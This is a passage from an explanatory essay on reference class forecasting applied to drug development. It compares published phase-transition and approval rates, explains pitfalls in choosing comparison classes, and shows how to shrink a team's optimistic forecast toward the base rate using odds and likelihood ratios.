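Pooling makes little difference in this example because the two classes have nearly the same pass rate. If four of the six close drugs had passed, their rate would have been 67%, but the pooled estimate would have been 38%. If 40 of 60 had passed, the rate would have been the same, but the pooled estimate would have been 57%, because 60 close cases deserve much more weight than six.

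The six close cases count against a team's forecast that its drug has a 70% chance, but they are too few to rule it out. Although 70% is within the range for those cases, two or fewer of the six would pass only about 7% of the time if the true rate were 70%. Most of the evidence against 70% comes from the looser class.

When Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied Hong Kong's roads, they could compare them with a narrow class of local projects or a broad international one. The 18 local projects had cost 11% more than estimated on average, while 863 road projects from 34 countries had cost 20% more. Because the local projects were few and their results varied widely, their average is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 points for the international average, so the gap between the two could be due to chance. But the Hong Kong projects took 8.9 years on average,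 against 5.5 for the international ones, which suggests that the foreign projects were not close matches. A planner could have defended using either figure, or one between them.

The number of cases needed depends on the question. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, recommends starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. For a yes-or-no question, 20 cases give only a rough answer. If 6 out of 20 drugs passed, the underlying rate could be from about 12% to 54%. If 30 out of 100 passed, the range would be about 21% to 40%.

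Each feature we match on makes the class smaller. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar and tested the method on 52 real projects. Forecasts became more accurate when they matched projects on more properties, but the classes shrank and the results became less reliable. If each property divided the projects in half, matching on two would leave 13 of the 52, and matching on three would leave six or seven.

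### Selecting cases by similarity

With thousands of past cases, researchers can test different ways of choosing a reference class. Theising, Wied and Ziggel did this for company sales in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021), using data on 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. They wanted an outside view that could correct financial analysts' biased sales forecasts.

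They build a separate class for each firm by choosing one characteristic, such as the operating margin (the share of sales income left after running costs), and finding the past firms that were closest to it on that measure. The later sales growth of those past firms is the forecast. For example, if sales fell at a tenth of them over the next three years, the new firm's sales are given a 10% chance of falling. To avoid hindsight, a three-year forecast made in 2010 can use only firms whose three-year results were known by then.

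The researchers then checked where each firm's actual growth fell within its forecast range. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about one firm in ten should land in the lowest tenth of its range, one in ten in the next tenth, and so on.

Grouping firms by industry is simpler and is common in valuing companies. It assumes that firms in the same industry are alike in the ways that matter, but some companies don't fit neatly into one industry. 3M makes many unrelated products, from sandpaper to sticky notes, and Amazon runs an online shop and rents out computing power. Few firms with the same industry label as either company have a similar business. Matching on past sales growth would instead compare Amazon with other firms that had grown fast, and 3M with firms that had grown more slowly, whatever they sold.

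Another approach is to sort firms into ten bands by sales, with a separate class for the largest 1%. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, points out that fixed bands can miss good matches. A firm near the edge of its band may have more in common with firms just across the line than with those at the far end of its own band.

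Theising also extended the similarity method to several characteristics at once. Past operating margins and sales growth worked particularly well. Condensing many characteristics into a few summary measures improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon. The method partly avoids the problem of shrinking classes because it selects firms that are similar overall, without requiring an exact match on every feature. It also requires at least 20 firms in each class.

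These tests mainly measure calibration, so they don't show how well the forecasts separate growing firms from shrinking ones. The classes also include only firms whose later sales are on record, so firms that went bankrupt within the forecast period are left out. The forecasts therefore show how fast a firm will grow if it survives, which may be much more optimistic than its overall prospects justify.

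### A procedure for choosing

Few kinds of intervention have records on that scale, so forecasters often have to use judgment to choose a class. They can make that judgment easier to check by working in a fixed order.

1. Fix the event and the starting stage. For our drug, the event could be moving on to phase III, counting from the day the first patient receives the drug in phase II. The stage can change the answer considerably. In Hong Kong, planners who accepted a 20% risk of going over budget needed to add 44% to the estimated cost of a road when the government first accepted the project in broad terms, but only 14% once it was ready for construction.

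2. Write down which cases count before looking at how they turned out. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took the 25 most recently completed Hong Kong road projects with a final cost above HK$100 million. A rule like this leaves little room for picking favourites, but it has a flaw, because the final cost is part of the outcome. A road with a budget of HK$90 million would get in if it ended up costing HK$110 million. A road with a budget of HK$110 million that came in at HK$90 million would not. This makes overruns look more common than they are, and a limit based on the estimated cost would avoid it.

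3. Include cases that people abandoned or never reported. Suppose 40 drugs entered phase II, of which 12 passed, 20 failed and 8 disappeared without any public result. Leaving out the missing eight gives a pass rate of 38%, while counting them as failures gives 30%. The lower figure is probably closer, since companies usually want investors to hear about a success. If all eight had passed, however, the rate would be 50%, so the forecaster should state how many results are missing.

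4. Work out the rate for two or three classes that a critic would accept as reasonable. Kahneman recommends this in the interview quoted by Conversable Economist. If the classes give similar rates, he says, the forecast is probably about right, and if they differ, the forecaster needs to think harder. Agreement is less reassuring when the classes share most of their members.

5. Report every rate, with the number of cases behind it. If three classes give 25%, 29% and 33%, an expert who says 70% has much the same gap to explain whichever class is best. If two classes give 15% and 60%, the choice of class is the main uncertainty, and a single average would hide it.

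An organisation that makes many forecasts can also settle some disagreements about which class to use by recording outcomes. Suppose one class gives a success rate of 20% and another gives 40% for the same type of drug. Out of 100 such drugs, about 20 should pass if the first rate is right and about 40 if the second is. The results will show which class was the better guide, or that both were wrong. This is much harder for someone who has to judge only one drug.

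### Signs of a bad choice

A reference class is less trustworthy if someone defined it after seeing the results. Suppose a team can choose whether to exclude old trials, small trials, foreign trials, trials by small companies and trials of reformulated drugs. Those five choices allow 32 classes, and some will have high success rates by luck, especially if they are small. The team can then pick a favourable class and find a sensible reason for each exclusion.

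Excluding cases after analysing the data can still be legitimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues dropped the pre-1993 Hong Kong projects at that stage, but the government's new method of assessing risk gave them a reason that did not depend on the results. Reporting the rate with and without the excluded cases helps readers see how much the decision mattered.

A class with hardly any failures is also suspect, because its failures may have been left out. If Fox had thought only of the curriculum teams that finished, he would have missed the 40% that never did. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore recommend including unsuccessful projects, but those are often the hardest to find. In Hong Kong, the researchers looked only at completed roads and acknowledged that badly run projects may keep poor records. A drug team that compares its candidate with well-known medicines also leaves out failures, since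 those medicines all passed their trials.

In a dispute, each side may choose the comparison class that favors it. American courts faced this problem when sentencing Charles Shonubi, who was arrested for smuggling heroin at New York's Kennedy Airport in 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, when he wasn't caught. To estimate that amount, prosecutors used the quantities officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport during the period of his trips. Nationality and airport were not obviously the right features to match. The class also included only smugglers who were caught, and they may have carried different amounts from those who got through.

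The legal scholar Edward Cheng discusses such cases in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, warning that people can manipulate the statistics if no principle favours one class over another. He proposes borrowing from model selection, the methods statisticians use to choose between competing models. These typically reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for each extra feature. A lawyer who wanted to count only Nigerian smugglers would then have to show that nationality improved the predictions enough to justify including it.

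This makes it harder to add a feature just because it helps one side, but it requires data on many cases, including details of the features in dispute. It also doesn't help if all the proposed classes are poor. If the new case differs from the members of a class much more than they differ from each other, the comparison is only an analogy, and the forecaster needs other methods.

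## Historical success rates for drug candidates

Anyone forecasting whether a new drug will succeed can start from published success rates, several of which are based on thousands of drugs. Estimates of the likelihood that a drug entering phase I will be approved range from under 7% to over 20%, largely because researchers count different things.

### The standard calculation

Researchers usually calculate a drug candidate's overall success rate by multiplying together the phase transition rates for each stage. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) quotes a widely used set of these rates for 2011 to 2020. They come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database, and cover 9,704 programmes (each one drug in development for one disease) at 1,779 companies.

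| Stage | Share that move on | Number entering, per 1,000 starting phase I | Likelihood of approval from this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 520 | 15.1% |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 150 | 52.4% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 87 | 90.6% |

From phase I, the chance of approval is 0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%, so about 79 of the 1,000 programmes succeed. For a drug that has reached phase II, we leave out the first number and get 15.1%. For a drug in phase III, we keep only the last two and get 52.4%.

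If the team that gave its drug a 70% chance of success meant reaching the market, the right base rate is 15%, not 29%. The team is then claiming that its drug is almost five times as likely to succeed as a typical one.

The success rates for each stage can be multiplied together because each applies only to programmes that reached that stage. The result, 7.9%, is the chance of approval for a hypothetical drug that faces the 2011 to 2020 success rates at every stage. It doesn't describe any real group of drugs. A drug takes 8 to 10 years to get from its first test in people to approval, so most programmes in phase III during that decade had entered phase I under earlier conditions.

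### Drugs or drug-disease pairs

Two other sources give quite different figures. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) updates the Biomedtracker rates to 2023. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) uses two other commercial databases with records of more than 21,000 compounds.

| Data | Years | What researchers counted | Approved, from phase I |
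|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedtracker | 2003–2011 | drug-disease pairs | 10.4% |
| Biomedtracker | 2003–2011 | each drug's lead disease | 15.3% |
| Biomedtracker | 2011–2020 | drug-disease pairs | 7.9% |
| Biomedtracker | 2014–2023 | drug-disease pairs | 6.7% |
| Trialtrove and Pharmaprojects | 2000–2015 | drug-disease pairs, phase by phase | 6.9% |
| Trialtrove and Pharmaprojects | 2000–2015 | drug-disease pairs, followed individually | 13.8% |
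| Trialtrove and Pharmaprojects | 2000–2015 | each drug's lead disease, followed individually | 21.6% |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | 2006–2022 | drugs at 18 large companies | 14.3% |

Suppose a company tests one antibody in four cancers. All four programmes reach phase III, where three fail, and the regulator approves the antibody for the fourth cancer. The success rate is 100% if we count drugs, but 25% if we count drug-disease pairs.

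Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per drug is the chance that a drug wins approval for at least one disease, and a drug tested in many diseases has more chances to do so. The rate per pair is the chance that a drug wins approval for one particular disease, which is the rate a team needs when forecasting a trial in that disease.

The difference is especially large for cancer drugs, because companies often try the same drug in many cancers. In the 2003–2011 data, cancer programmes that entered phase I had an estimated 6.7% chance of approval, compared with 13.2% for lead diseases, meaning the disease in which each drug has got furthest. If a drug fails in its lead disease, Biomedtracker labels another disease in which testing continues as the lead. This hides some failures, so the lead-disease rate is close to a best case for each drug.

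### Skipped phases and unfinished programmes

Wong and colleagues estimated success rates of 13.8% and 6.9% from the same records. They got 6.9% with the usual method, which uses only the phase transitions that appear in the data. To get 13.8%, they followed each programme from start to finish and filled in missing phases. For example, if a drug appeared in phase I and phase III but not phase II, they assumed it had passed phase II.

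The way we count programmes with no phase II on record can change the estimated success rate considerably. Suppose the records contain 100 finished phase II programmes, of which 20 went on to phase III, and another 30 programmes that appear in phase III with no phase II on record. The usual method leaves out those 30 and gives 20 out of 100, or 20%. If we count those 30 as having passed phase II, we get 50 out of 130, or 38%.

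Filling the gaps makes sense partly because some records are missing, and ignoring those drugs would make the success rate too low. Companies also skip phase II when early results look strong, as Biogen did with its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, but a drug that skips phase II hasn't passed it. Filling gaps can also add successes without adding the matching failures. If a drug succeeds in an unrecorded phase II trial, researchers can find it later in phase III, but a drug that fails leaves no later record.

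Unfinished programmes cause a different problem. In a simplified example with only two phases before approval, 50 of 100 programmes fail in phase I and 50 enter phase II. So far, 5 of those 50 have been approved, 5 have failed and 40 are still running.

- If we multiply the rates for finished programmes, we get 50% × 50% = 25%.
- If we drop the 40 unfinished programmes from the total, we get 5 out of 60, or 8%.
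- If we count them as failures, we get 5 out of 100, or 5%.

The second and third answers are too low because the data already include all the early failures but are missing most of the later successes. The first is better, provided the finished programmes are typical of those still running. Wong and colleagues' formula for the whole path drops unfinished programmes from the total, which lowers their estimate, while filling in skipped phases raises it.

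Researchers also have to decide when a programme with no reported activity has ended. Wong and colleagues treated one as over if nothing followed within 360 days of phase I, 540 days of phase II or 900 days of phase III. A programme that paused for two years after phase II while the company raised money would count as a failure.

Their published figures are also inconsistent. The three phase rates for programmes followed individually are 66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0%, which multiply to 22.8%, but the published overall rate is 13.8%. Unfinished programmes could explain part of that gap. But the phase-by-phase overall rate should simply be the product of its three phase rates, which is 8.7%, and the published figure is 6.9%.

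The 58.3% success rate for phase II needs particular care because it is twice the Biomedtracker rate, and a team that quoted it could make a 70% forecast look only slightly optimistic.

### Large companies

Schuhmacher and colleagues used a more direct method. They counted the active ingredients that 18 large drug companies tested between 2006 and 2022, and the new drugs that the FDA approved for those companies in the same years. They didn't need to multiply success rates across phases, and drugs that skipped a phase caused no difficulty. Their success rate of 14.3% is more comparable to the lead-disease rate of 15.3% than to the 10.4% for drug-disease pairs, because they counted drugs and only first approvals.

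The 14.3% approval rate is an unweighted average across 18 companies, so Novo Nordisk, with 29 ingredients, counts as much as Pfizer, with 234. Pooling all the companies gives 274 approvals from 2,092 ingredients, or 13.1%.

The reported company rates run from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen, but the Amgen figure appears to be a mistake. The published data list 13 approvals from 95 ingredients for Amgen, which is 13.7%. A rate of 22.8% would require 57 ingredients, and the total of 2,092 ingredients is correct only if Amgen had 95. With Amgen at 13.7%, Novo Nordisk has the highest rate, at 20.7%, and the average falls to 13.8%.

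The 18 companies may not differ much in their true success rates. If they all had the same true rate of 13.1%, luck alone would produce about as much spread as there is in the data. A company's position near the top of the list is therefore a weak reason for its team to make a high forecast.

Large companies' rates may also look better because of the drugs they buy. Between 2015 and 2021, 65% of major companies' new FDA-approved drugs came from other organizations, mostly biotech firms. When a large company buys a drug that has already passed phase II, it adds a strong candidate to its record, which excludes the small firms' failures. But drugs that entered trials in 2021 had almost no time to win approval by 2022, which lowers the rate. Schuhmacher and colleagues could not correct for trials that overlapped the start or end of the study period.

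The Biomedtracker data cover many more small firms. From 2003 to 2011, 85% of the 835 companies were emerging biotechs, though 33 large firms ran almost half the programmes.

### Differences between diseases

The likelihood of approval varies a lot by disease, and so do the estimates for any one disease.

| Disease area | Biomedtracker, 2003–2011 | Trialtrove and Pharmaprojects, 2000–2015 | Biomedtracker, 2014–2023 |
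|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 6.7% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Heart and circulation | 7.1% | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Brain and nerves | 9.4% | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| Autoimmune | 12.7% | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Infectious disease | 16.7% | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| All programmes | 10.4% | 13.8% | 6.7% |

Cancer drugs have a success rate well below average in all three datasets, so a cancer team should start lower than the industry figure. The rate for heart drugs is below average in both Biomedtracker columns but almost twice the average in Wong and colleagues' data. The difference in periods covered probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A heart-drug team should report both figures rather than choose between them.

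The ranking of disease areas can also change over time. Respiratory drugs had a success rate of 11.1% in 2003–2011, slightly above average. In 2014–2023, they had the lowest rate of the disease areas that Chancellor lists, at 4.5%, while blood diseases had the highest, at 19.1%.

Cancer programmes made up 42% of the programmes in Wong and colleagues' data, and excluding them raises the overall likelihood of approval from 13.8% to 20.9%. A team working on another disease should therefore avoid an industry-wide average that includes cancer if a better match is available.

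Even a disease area can be too broad a category for checking a forecast. In 2003–2011, 34% of autoimmune programmes passed phase II, but only 16% of those for rheumatoid arthritis did (10 of 63). Some diseases have too few programmes for their pass rates to be used alone. Head and neck cancer's 50% pass rate in phase II, for example, comes from just 12 programmes.

### Changes over time

The Biomedtracker rates have fallen with each update, but mainly in phase I.

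| | 2003–2011 | 2011–2020 | 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass phase I | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| Pass phase II | 32.4% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Pass phase III | 60.1% | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Pass regulator's review | 83.2% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Approved, from phase I | 10.4% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Approved, from phase II | 16.2% | 15.1% | 14.1% |

If the phase I rate had stayed at 64.5%, the latest likelihood of approval would be 9.1% instead of 6.7%. For a drug that has already reached phase II, the chance of approval has fallen by only about two percentage points. The choice of years therefore matters much more to a team entering phase I than to one entering phase II.

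Chancellor suggests that companies now use phase I to look for early signs that a drug works, as well as to test its safety, and drop weak drugs sooner. That would be a sensible way to save money, but if it were the whole explanation, the drugs that reached later phases should pass more often, and they have passed less often. Chancellor also points to harder diseases, more competition from existing drugs and the growing share of cancer programmes.

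Records from ClinicalTrials.gov also show a decline. Across 20,398 drug-disease programmes, the likelihood of approval fell from 10.0% for 2003–2011, close to Biomedtracker's 10.4%, to about 5% in recent years. The calculation used overlapping nine-year periods, the last of which was 2015–2023. Part of the recent fall in phase III success came from a burst of COVID-19 trials, most of which failed. A team developing a drug for another disease has little reason to lower its estimate of success because of those trials.

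The decline has not been steady. *Trends in clinical success rates* (Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller) found that the chance of getting from phase I to launch fell from 16.4% in 1996–1999 to 7.5% in 2008–2011, then rose to 11.6% in 2012–2014. IQVIA (2026), a company that sells data and services to drug makers, reports that industry-wide success rates are now stable.

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden et al., 2026) covers the longest period of the sources here, with 60 published failure rates for drugs tested from 1963 to 2017. Converted to success rates, they average about 10% for the 1960s, 19% for the 1970s, 21% for the 1980s, 12% for the 1990s and 9% for both the 2000s and the 2010s. The success rate was therefore no higher in the 2010s than in the 1960s, although it was about twice as high in the 1970s and 1980s.

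These averages are rough. The early figures come mostly from surveys of companies and often cover fewer than 100 drugs, while some later ones cover thousands. The researchers gave each figure equal weight and mixed different ways of counting. They conclude "with high certainty" that about 91% of candidates failed in the 2010s, but many of the studies overlap in time and draw on the same few databases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

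### Why drugs fail

Filipova and colleagues also collected the reasons that researchers and companies gave for stopping drugs. On average, 77% of failures had biological causes, mainly that the drug didn't work well enough or wasn't safe. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes. Since developers test drugs on animals first, Filipova and colleagues argue that animal tests are poor at predicting effects in people.

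Dr Groenen disputed this in a published letter, and Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) set out his objections in their reply, *Six decades of evidence*. Groenen argues that when a drug fails to help patients, the cause may not be biological, because its developers may have chosen the wrong target in the body, the wrong patients or the wrong dose. He also points out that the data leave out every drug that was dropped because of animal tests.

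The second objection, that clinical failure rates leave out the drugs animal tests stopped, is strong. Suppose animal tests correctly stop 900 of 1,000 candidates, and 90 of the remaining 100 fail in people. The clinical failure rate is 90%, even though the tests removed most of the bad drugs. Filipova and colleagues accept that the missing drugs limit any judgment of how well animal tests predict. They reply that nobody knows how those drugs would have done in people, and that they were counting reported reasons rather than measuring the accuracy of animal tests.

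*The 5% Problem*, a review of research on animal testing, offers a partial defence. It accepts that a drug can miss approval for reasons unrelated to animal tests, such as money or manufacturing. But when a drug fails because it doesn't work in people, an animal study had usually suggested it would work. This is a fair point about individual drugs, but it doesn't show how many bad drugs the tests caught.

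The 77% figure is more useful for separating a drug's chance of working from its chance of advancing to the next phase. About 71% of programmes fail phase II. If 23% of those failures have non-biological causes, then about 16 of every 100 programmes stop for non-biological reasons. Had those programmes continued and passed at the same rate as the rest, the overall pass rate would have been about 35% instead of 29%.

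That is only a rough guide, because the 77% covers all phases and some companies may call a disappointing result a strategic decision. Still, it suggests that business decisions explain only a small part of the gap between 29% and a team's forecast of 70%.

### What counts as success

The success rates above measure how often drugs pass a phase or win approval. Other published success rates measure how often trials have good results, and these are usually much higher than the likelihood of approval.

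Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) compared new treatments with existing ones in a review, *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*. According to a summary of the review, *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials*, the new treatments did better slightly more than half the time across 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. We would expect a result near half if researchers run such trials only when they are unsure which treatment is better, as medical ethics requires.

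A team that used this figure to give its new drug a 50% chance of success would probably be too optimistic, because a treatment can count as better on a small difference that might be due to luck. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* describes a review of US National Cancer Institute trials. Researchers favoured the new treatment in 41% of comparisons, but only 24% of results were statistically significant in its favour. The reviewers concluded that 25% to 50% of new cancer treatments succeed, depending on the definition of success. The trials were also publicly funded, and many drugs fail before they reach a large comparison with an existing treatment.

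A rate based on significant results can also mislead because of which diseases it includes. Citeline (2026), the company behind Biomedtracker, reports an average trial success rate of 42% in 2025, up from 31% in 2024. This average covers only diseases with at least 25 positive trials. That threshold favors diseases with many successes, so the figure is likely too high for diseases in general.

The pass rate for a single phase can be much higher than the likelihood of approval. IQVIA reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed phase I in the latest three-year period. If these programmes then passed each later phase at the 2011–2020 rates, about 11% of those entering phase I would be approved (0.75 × 0.151), compared with the historical 7.9%.

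Success rates depend on what counts as approval. From 2005 to 2011, the FDA approved 57% of applications at the first review and eventually approved about 87%, including those that companies resubmitted after answering its objections. The lower figure is more relevant to a company that needs approval by a certain date. The 2003–2011 Biomedtracker rates count a drug as a failure if its developer dropped it in the United States, even if European regulators approved it, as happened with the diabetes drug vildagliptin.

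Approval is also a poor guide to sales. AbbVie had the lowest approval rate of the 18 large companies, yet its arthritis drug Humira brought in nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. Humira's later approvals for other diseases made money for the company but did not raise its rate of first approvals. An investor who wants to know whether a drug will pay for itself needs a separate sales forecast.

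### Checklist for reading a published rate

1. **Event.** Write down what had to happen for a case to count as a success, and in which country. If the forecast is about something else, find another rate or change the forecast.
2. **Starting point.** Check which phase the drugs were entering. For a drug already in phase II, a rate from phase I is too low.
3. **Unit.** Use a rate per drug-disease pair for a forecast about one disease, and a rate per drug for a forecast that the drug will win approval for anything.
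4. **Missing phases.** Find out whether the researchers credited drugs with phases that don't appear in the records. A phase II pass rate above 50% for all drugs is a reason to look.
5. **Unfinished programmes.** See whether programmes still running count as failures, drop out of the total or drop out only of the phase they are in. Check how long a programme had to be silent before the researchers treated it as over.
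6. **Companies, diseases and years.** Look for a rate from similar companies working on the same disease in recent years. Check how many cases remain.
7. **Arithmetic.** Multiply the phase rates and see whether they give the published total. If they don't, look for an explanation before using any of the figures.

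## Weighing the base rate against the expert's estimate

The team entering phase II gives its drug a 70% chance of passing, and 28.9% of past programmes passed. If the team knows something useful about the drug but also tends to overrate it, the best forecast lies between the two figures. How far to move towards the base rate depends on how well such forecasts have predicted past results.

### The five-step correction

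In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to make this correction. They had found that people usually make predictions as extreme as their impressions. For example, an editor who likes a novel more than 95% of similar books will tend to predict sales in the top 5%. But book sales are hard to predict, and the editor will have overrated some of the most impressive manuscripts. As a group, the manuscripts the editor likes most will sell less well than the editor expects, so a good prediction is closer to the average for books of that type. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage.

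The method has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average outcome in that class and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Ask the expert for an estimate based on the details of the case.
4. Estimate how well such estimates predict outcomes, as a number r between 0 (no relation) and 1 (perfect prediction). For quantities such as sales, r is the correlation between past estimates and results.
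5. Correct the estimate with this formula:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

Suppose books of one type sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. Flyvbjerg and colleagues apply the same formula to a railway that planners expect to cost $4 billion, although similar lines have cost $7 billion on average. With r again at 0.6, the corrected cost is $5.2 billion.

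If r is 0.4 for the drug, the corrected forecast is 28.9% + 0.4 × (70% − 28.9%), or about 45%. If the team's forecasts had no relation to results, r would be 0 and the corrected forecast would be the base rate. If r were 1, the forecast would stay at 70%.

When the expert predicts a quantity, the range around the estimate needs correcting too. Kahneman and Tversky start with the range for the whole reference class and multiply its width by √(1 − r²). If r is 0.4, the range for one book is still 92% as wide as the range for all books of its type, so an expert with that record has little reason to give a narrow range.

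### Working in odds

The formula also works with odds instead of percentages. Odds are a better measure of how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. A fact that doubles the odds moves a forecast from 50% to 67%, from 90% to 95%, or from 1% to 2%. The evidence is equally strong each time, although the forecast rises by 17, 5 and 1 percentage points respectively. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to their natural logarithm, so equal distances on this log-odds scale represent equally strong evidence.

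The base rate of 28.9% has log-odds of −0.90, and the team's estimate of 70% has log-odds of 0.85. The gap is 1.75, and 40% of that is 0.70. Adding this to −0.90 gives −0.20, which converts back to a probability of 45%.

The two scales agree closely for this drug, but they can differ a lot when an expert is nearly certain.

| r | Expert says 70%, using percentages | Expert says 70%, using log-odds | Expert says 99%, using percentages | Expert says 99%, using log-odds |
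|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 37% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 45% | 57% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 54% | 71% | 92% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 99% | 99% |

On the log-odds scale, 99% is a much stronger claim than 95%, because it means odds of 99 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. Treating it as much stronger is right if the expert chooses numbers carefully. But if the expert says 99% just to mean "very likely", the forecast will be given too much weight, so it is sensible to cap forecasts at, say, 95% before correcting them. A forecast of 100% has to be capped, because its log-odds are infinite.

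### Starting from the base rate

Another approach is to ignore the expert's overall forecast and measure the strength of the evidence for this drug. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is among drugs that pass divided by how common it is among drugs that fail. If 40% of drugs that pass phase II had shown a certain early sign of working, compared with 20% of those that fail, the likelihood ratio is 2.

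We then multiply the odds of the base rate by this ratio. This raises the odds from 0.41 to 0.81, or a 45% chance of passing. We can check this by counting. Out of 1,000 drugs, 289 pass and 711 fail. About 116 of the passes and 142 of the failures have the early sign, so 116 of the 258 drugs with the sign pass, or 45%.

Raising the estimate from 28.9% to 70% requires a likelihood ratio of 5.7, so the team's evidence would have to be almost six times as common among drugs that pass as among drugs that fail. Shrinking the forecast toward the base rate on the log-odds scale, with r at 0.4, has the same effect as cutting that ratio to 2.

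The team can now look for features of its drug that past data have linked to success. Two of the best documented are genetic evidence for the drug's target and the use of a biomarker to select patients.

### Genetic support for the target

Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the target. If people born with a variant of the gene for that protein are more or less likely to get a disease, changing the protein with a drug may also affect the disease. Evidence from laboratory and animal studies is less direct because it doesn't come from observing the disease in people.

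In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) compared the success rates of drug programs with and without genetic support. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from Pharmaprojects and searched genetic databases for a link between the target's gene and the same or a very similar disease. They found one for 2,166 pairs, or 7.3%. These pairs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as the others.

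The 2.6 figure covers the whole path from phase I to launch, but a team could easily misapply it to phase II alone. Multiplying the phase II base rate by 2.6 gives 75%, which would make a forecast of 70% look modest. Minikel and colleagues calculated the 2.6 by multiplying the ratios for three separate steps. If those ratios were equal, each would be about 1.4. In most disease areas, genetic support mattered least in phase I. If it made no difference there and mattered equally in the other two steps, the ratio for each of those two would be about 1.6.

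About 5% of the pairs in trials had genetic support. If drugs with support pass phase II 1.4 to 1.6 times as often as the rest, they would pass about 39% to 45% of the time, compared with about 28% for the rest. Genetic support would then multiply the base rate's odds by roughly 1.6 to 2. That adjustment is substantial, but it doesn't raise the probability to the team's 70%.

A published ratio may compare success rates or odds, so it is important to check which. Doubling a success rate of 28.9% gives 58%, while doubling its odds gives a success rate of 45%. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, which applies the same approach to 37,377 target-disease pairs, calculates both measures.

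Some genetic evidence is worth more than the average. The ratio was 3.7 for evidence from Mendelian diseases, which are caused by changes in a single gene, perhaps partly because researchers can be more certain which gene is responsible. Studies of common diseases often link the disease to a stretch of DNA that contains several genes, and the ratio was higher when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right one. The size of the gene's effect on the disease made no clear difference, so a team shouldn't raise its estimate because the effect is large. The ratio also varied by disease area, and was above 2 in 11 of 17 areas and above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases.

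The ratio describes target-disease pairs, and a pair can succeed even if one company's drug fails, because several companies may test drugs against the same target. Minikel and colleagues also compared how far each drug progressed in the different diseases companies had tested it for. The odds of reaching a later stage were 82% higher for diseases with genetic support. This suggests that the advantage also applies to individual drugs, although it isn't a phase II figure.

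The ratio also applies only to drugs that have already entered trials, so it doesn't mean that most genes linked to a disease would make good targets. By 2020, studies of common genetic variants had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, and only one of those was the target of a launched diabetes drug that didn't also have Mendelian evidence.

The main uncertainty is whether the advantage will be the same for drugs that companies choose because of genetic evidence. Two earlier studies, including *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found an advantage for targets with genetic support. However, *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review, points out that researchers found most of those genetic links after the drug programmes had begun. The review adds that newer genetic methods could make the true benefit larger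 than those studies suggested. The benefit could also be smaller, for example if companies use genetic evidence to justify taking on harder targets. Until enough programmes chosen this way have results, a likelihood ratio nearer 1.6 than 2 seems reasonable for phase II.

### Selecting patients by biomarker

A biomarker is a measurable feature of the body, such as a tumour mutation, that can help researchers choose patients likely to respond to a drug. Wong and colleagues used data from 2005 to 2015 to compare programmes that chose patients this way with programmes that did not.

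| | Without biomarker | With biomarker |
|---|---|---|
| Pass phase II, all diseases | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Pass phase II, cancer | 17.4% | 38.8% |
| Approved from phase I, all diseases | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Approved from phase I, cancer | 1.6% | 10.7% |

The odds of passing phase II were 1.7 times as high with a biomarker as without one across all diseases, and 3 times as high for cancer alone. The overall comparison understates the difference because 742 of the 840 phase II programmes with biomarkers were for cancer, which has a low pass rate. Outside cancer, 36 of 98 programmes with biomarkers passed, or 37%, compared with about 32% of those without. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a team working on a disease other than cancer has little basis for a large adjustment.

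The advantage also depends on which trials count as biomarker trials. When Wong and colleagues included trials that were testing whether a new biomarker was useful, the overall advantage disappeared. A team should claim the adjustment only if it is using a biomarker to select patients, not if it is still testing whether the biomarker works.

Drugs tested with biomarkers may have succeeded more often partly because companies use biomarkers mostly for drugs whose biology they understand well. Their success rate is still useful for forecasting a new drug that resembles them. But adding a biomarker to the trial of a poorly understood drug may raise its chances by much less than the past difference in success rates.

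### Why the effects can't simply be multiplied

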